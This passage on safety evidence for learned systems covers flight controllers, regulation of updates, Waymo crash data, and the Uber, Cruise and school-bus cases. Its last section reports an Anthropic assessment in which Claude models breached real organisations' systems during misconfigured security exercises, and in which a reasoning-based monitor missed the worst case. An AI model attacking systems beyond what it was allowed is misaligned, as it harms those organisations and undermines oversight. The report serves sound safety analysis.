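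However, the margins apply to only one set of weights, because Bosworth calculated them with the weights fixed at their average during a test manoeuvre. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre in flight at the −1.5 setting, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The learning continued to strengthen the control response, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. Larson and colleagues mention a Lyapunov proof for the controller, but it guarantees only that errors and weights stay bounded, not that the weights settle, so the system fell short of the first two of Wilkinson and colleagues' objectives.

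It did better on the others, within the limits of the test. Sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. Disengaging caused only mild jolts, although the team had ruled out testing larger tail failures partly because the jolt would have been too great. The flights did not test whether software could choose the right moment to engage the networks, because the crew did that by hand, with up to 14 switch and button presses. Bomben and colleagues concluded that needing so much tuning contradicted the design's promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

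### Updates after release

Many developers avoid having a system learn in operation by collecting data from use, retraining the model in the laboratory and releasing a new frozen version. Evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one, so developers and regulators have to agree on what triggers a new review. Obvious triggers are new weights, a new sensor or a wider operating domain.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the case assumes that a car keeps 1 metre away from pedestrians, frequent closer passes are a warning even if nobody gets hurt. Close passes by one car may point to a dirty sensor, while close passes across a fleet may point to a fault in the design or the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for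 such indicators.

Interventions by a monitor can serve the same purpose. Suppose a safety case assumes that a network endangers the car once in 1,000 hours and that the monitor fails on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, which gives one accident in a million hours. If the monitor intervenes once in 100 hours after an update, the accident rate may have risen tenfold, even though no accident has happened yet. Before concluding this, engineers would need to check how many of the interventions were false alarms.

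The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets developers get certain changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The plan's three parts describe the intended changes, set out how the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assess the benefits and risks. A developer who follows the authorised plan does not need a new submission for each change, but the device must keep its intended use. Plans can cover automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals.

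For example, a plan for software that flags strokes on brain scans might allow retraining for new scanners, provided that each version passes a stated test. This moves part of the review from the model to the procedure for changing it, which is sensible if the limits are tight. A careless test could still permit a slow decline. If it lets the detection rate fall by 1 percentage point with each version, ten updates could lower the rate from 95% to 85%. Reviewers should require a comparison of each new version with the one they originally authorised.

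The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects the vehicle's approval. Aviation is more restrictive. Its planned standard is for frozen models, so it would not cover a controller that learned in flight, as the F-15's did.

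## What deployed systems and accident investigations show

Records of systems in use can expose hazards that developers did not foresee, because real traffic includes conditions they did not test. Fleet records show how often crashes happen on average over many miles, while case reports reconstruct a single event and can show why it happened. Both kinds of record include the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

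### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
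|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rates as exact, which is reasonable because those rates come from billions of miles. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo's cars were in only 3 such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58.

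The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities, but even without the adjustment the reduction would be about 74%.

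The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Quartz (2026) mentions another criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

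None of this is likely to reverse the result, because that would require the true human injury rate to be less than a fifth of the estimate. The size of the advantage is less certain. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, so the average is a poor predictor of the reduction in a new city.

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

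### What a good average leaves open

A software fault that caused one extra serious-injury crash in every 100 million miles would have added about three crashes to Waymo's record so far, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have been 90% instead of 95%. A reviewer who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect a fault.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. This makes the average more precise, but a fault that appeared in one release and lasted two months would affect only a small part of the record. For the same reason, the average is weak evidence about the next release.

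Some hazards never enter the record. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the table. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, published two recalls in 2026 that show similar gaps. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. In the other recall, NHTSA warned that the cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The crash comparison excludes freeways, so even a collision there would not have changed it.

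The count of crashes also doesn't show what the car contributed to each one. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. Waymo has about half as many of these collisions per mile as human drivers do, so their share is higher mostly because other types of crash have fallen further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, also finds smaller shares of intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But Waymo does not publish who was at fault, and a car that brakes for no reason can cause another vehicle to hit it from behind.

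In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model showed an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The crash count records all of this as one entry, so it doesn't separate the quick braking from the possibly excessive approach speed.

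Reviewers can use case reports to separate the different contributions to a system hazard. For each case, they need to know whether the behaviour was learned or programmed, what in the rest of the system made it hazardous, and whether evidence available before release could have revealed it.

### The Uber test car in 2018

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had plenty of time to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 110 metres away from her. The car in the earlier stopping-distance example needed 57 metres to stop from almost the same speed, even though it accelerated for the first half second.

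The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that it labelled her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" at different times, and these label changes kept erasing her movement history. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

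Once the software detected an imminent collision, two other features delayed or prevented braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second while alerting the human operator. Uber's engineers had added it to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The NTSB also found that the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact of a crash it could no longer avoid, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

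The changing labels probably came from a learned classifier. The rule that discarded the pedestrian's movement history, the one-second delay and the limit on emergency braking were design decisions. In Smith and colleagues' terms, the hazard contribution began as an unexpected error, because nobody had written requirements for people crossing at such a place. Better training might have produced a steadier label, but changing any of the three design decisions could have reduced the harm without changing the classifier.

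These decisions were so dangerous because the operator was the only backup. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. PBL wrote in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on a mailing list for safety engineers, that Uber did this because the Volvo's radar and its own could interfere with each other. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. A reviewer should therefore have treated operator inattention as a likely failure of the backup.

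PBL argues that any proper hazard identification would have found the problem with the object categories. The argument is convincing because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Uber could have anticipated this without millions of test miles, and a few runs on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle would probably have exposed the failure. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving.

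### The Cruise dragging in 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

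| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
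| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The initial acceleration depended on a learned function, which predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane before the car arrived. The prediction was accurate, like the distance to the removed lane marking, but it still contributed to a hazard because the car reached the crossing faster. Koopman points out that Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction would have passed a test that scored only its accuracy.

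The car registered a side impact in error. The pedestrian was so close that the car's own body partly hid her from its laser sensors. The public version of Exponent's report contains redactions, and Koopman's account does not establish whether the function that judged the type of impact was learned. Pulling over was a designed response, meant to bring the car to a stable stop out of traffic, and a mapping error helped trigger it.

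Pulling over, the backup action, is sensible after a scrape along the side but dangerous with a person under the car, and here it caused the second part of the injury. The response relied on a single uncertain judgement, and no human had to confirm it. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The car stopped after 20 feet only because its software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

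Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the crash, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman disagrees because the car was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Exponent's own report also lists the failure to anticipate the pedestrian's return to the lane as a contributing factor, which supports Koopman's view.

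The dragging was easier to foresee than the crash. An analyst only had to ask what the car would do after hitting someone and losing track of them, without imagining a hit-and-run by another driver. Developers could then have tested the answer with a dummy. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a review that looked only for broken parts would have missed the hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about complex systems in general.

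Outsiders nearly missed the most important part of the crash, the car's dragging of a pedestrian. Cruise acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. An accident record is only useful for a safety review if it covers everything the car did.

### Waymo and the school buses

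US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The software had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

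Neither part was necessarily faulty by itself. The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. As with Uber's classifier and tracking code, engineers had to examine both parts together to find the hazard.

The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and 12 traffic citations, with no collisions. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the wide release. The company started installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after that first case.

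Random testing before release could easily have missed the fault. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If that means at least 2,000, the 12 citations are fewer than one per 1,000 encounters, and a test with 300 encounters would probably have contained no violation that led to a citation. Other violations went uncited, so the true violation rate was higher. A directed search would have had a better chance of finding the fault. Its designers could have asked when the rule about obstructing priority vehicles conflicts with the duty to wait, then simulated cars waiting in front of stopped buses in many positions.

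The August release may not explain every violation. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the release, something else must have caused it. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it thought earlier incidents of this kind were likely, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate error was human, but the software had requested help when it could safely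 have waited, and then acted on a single wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The later incidents may have had several causes. The investigation aims, among other things, to identify them, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

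Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. It told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's own cars had about two dozen there. The claim may be true, but these counts can't establish it without the number of buses each group met. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating with a known fault of this kind. A company could settle this in advance by stating in its safety case how many violations would lead it to take the cars off the road at school times.

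Waymo's filing does not state whether the prediction method was learned, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company also discussed collecting data on the buses' light patterns with the school district. This suggests that recognising the signals, which is probably a learned task, was part of the problem too.

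Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell whether a fault was learned or programmed, and the difference affects how to judge a remedy. If Waymo changed a written rule about which duty comes first, a reviewer could read the new rule and check where it applies, but a retrained network would need new tests. A regulator can demand this information and should do so before accepting that a recall has fixed the fault.

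### Claude models in misconfigured tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude language models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

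Anthropic's explanation changed as it collected more evidence. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. It later reran parts of the recorded sessions with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. In the most serious incident, clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning about that evidence and to recklessness in pursuing a task. These tendencies came from training rather than explicit programming. Reviewers therefore cannot establish why a model acted from its stated reasons alone.

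These tendencies became dangerous because the internet connection was open, the instructions did not state which systems the model could attack, and the safeguards of the released products were switched off, as is usual in such exercises. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one afterwards, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At a rate of 80%, five runs would almost certainly have exposed the behaviour. The audits therefore missed it because of their test conditions, not because they ran too few trials. The school bus case differed because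 the fault there was also rare. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulated results carry over to real systems.

The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it relied on that reasoning and treated the surroundings as simulated. A car has the same weakness if its emergency brake depends on the main network's view of the road.

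Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, even with full access to its models and training data. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. A later scan of about 481 million records found no further cases as severe. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside organisation, access to the records and its staff for an independent investigation.
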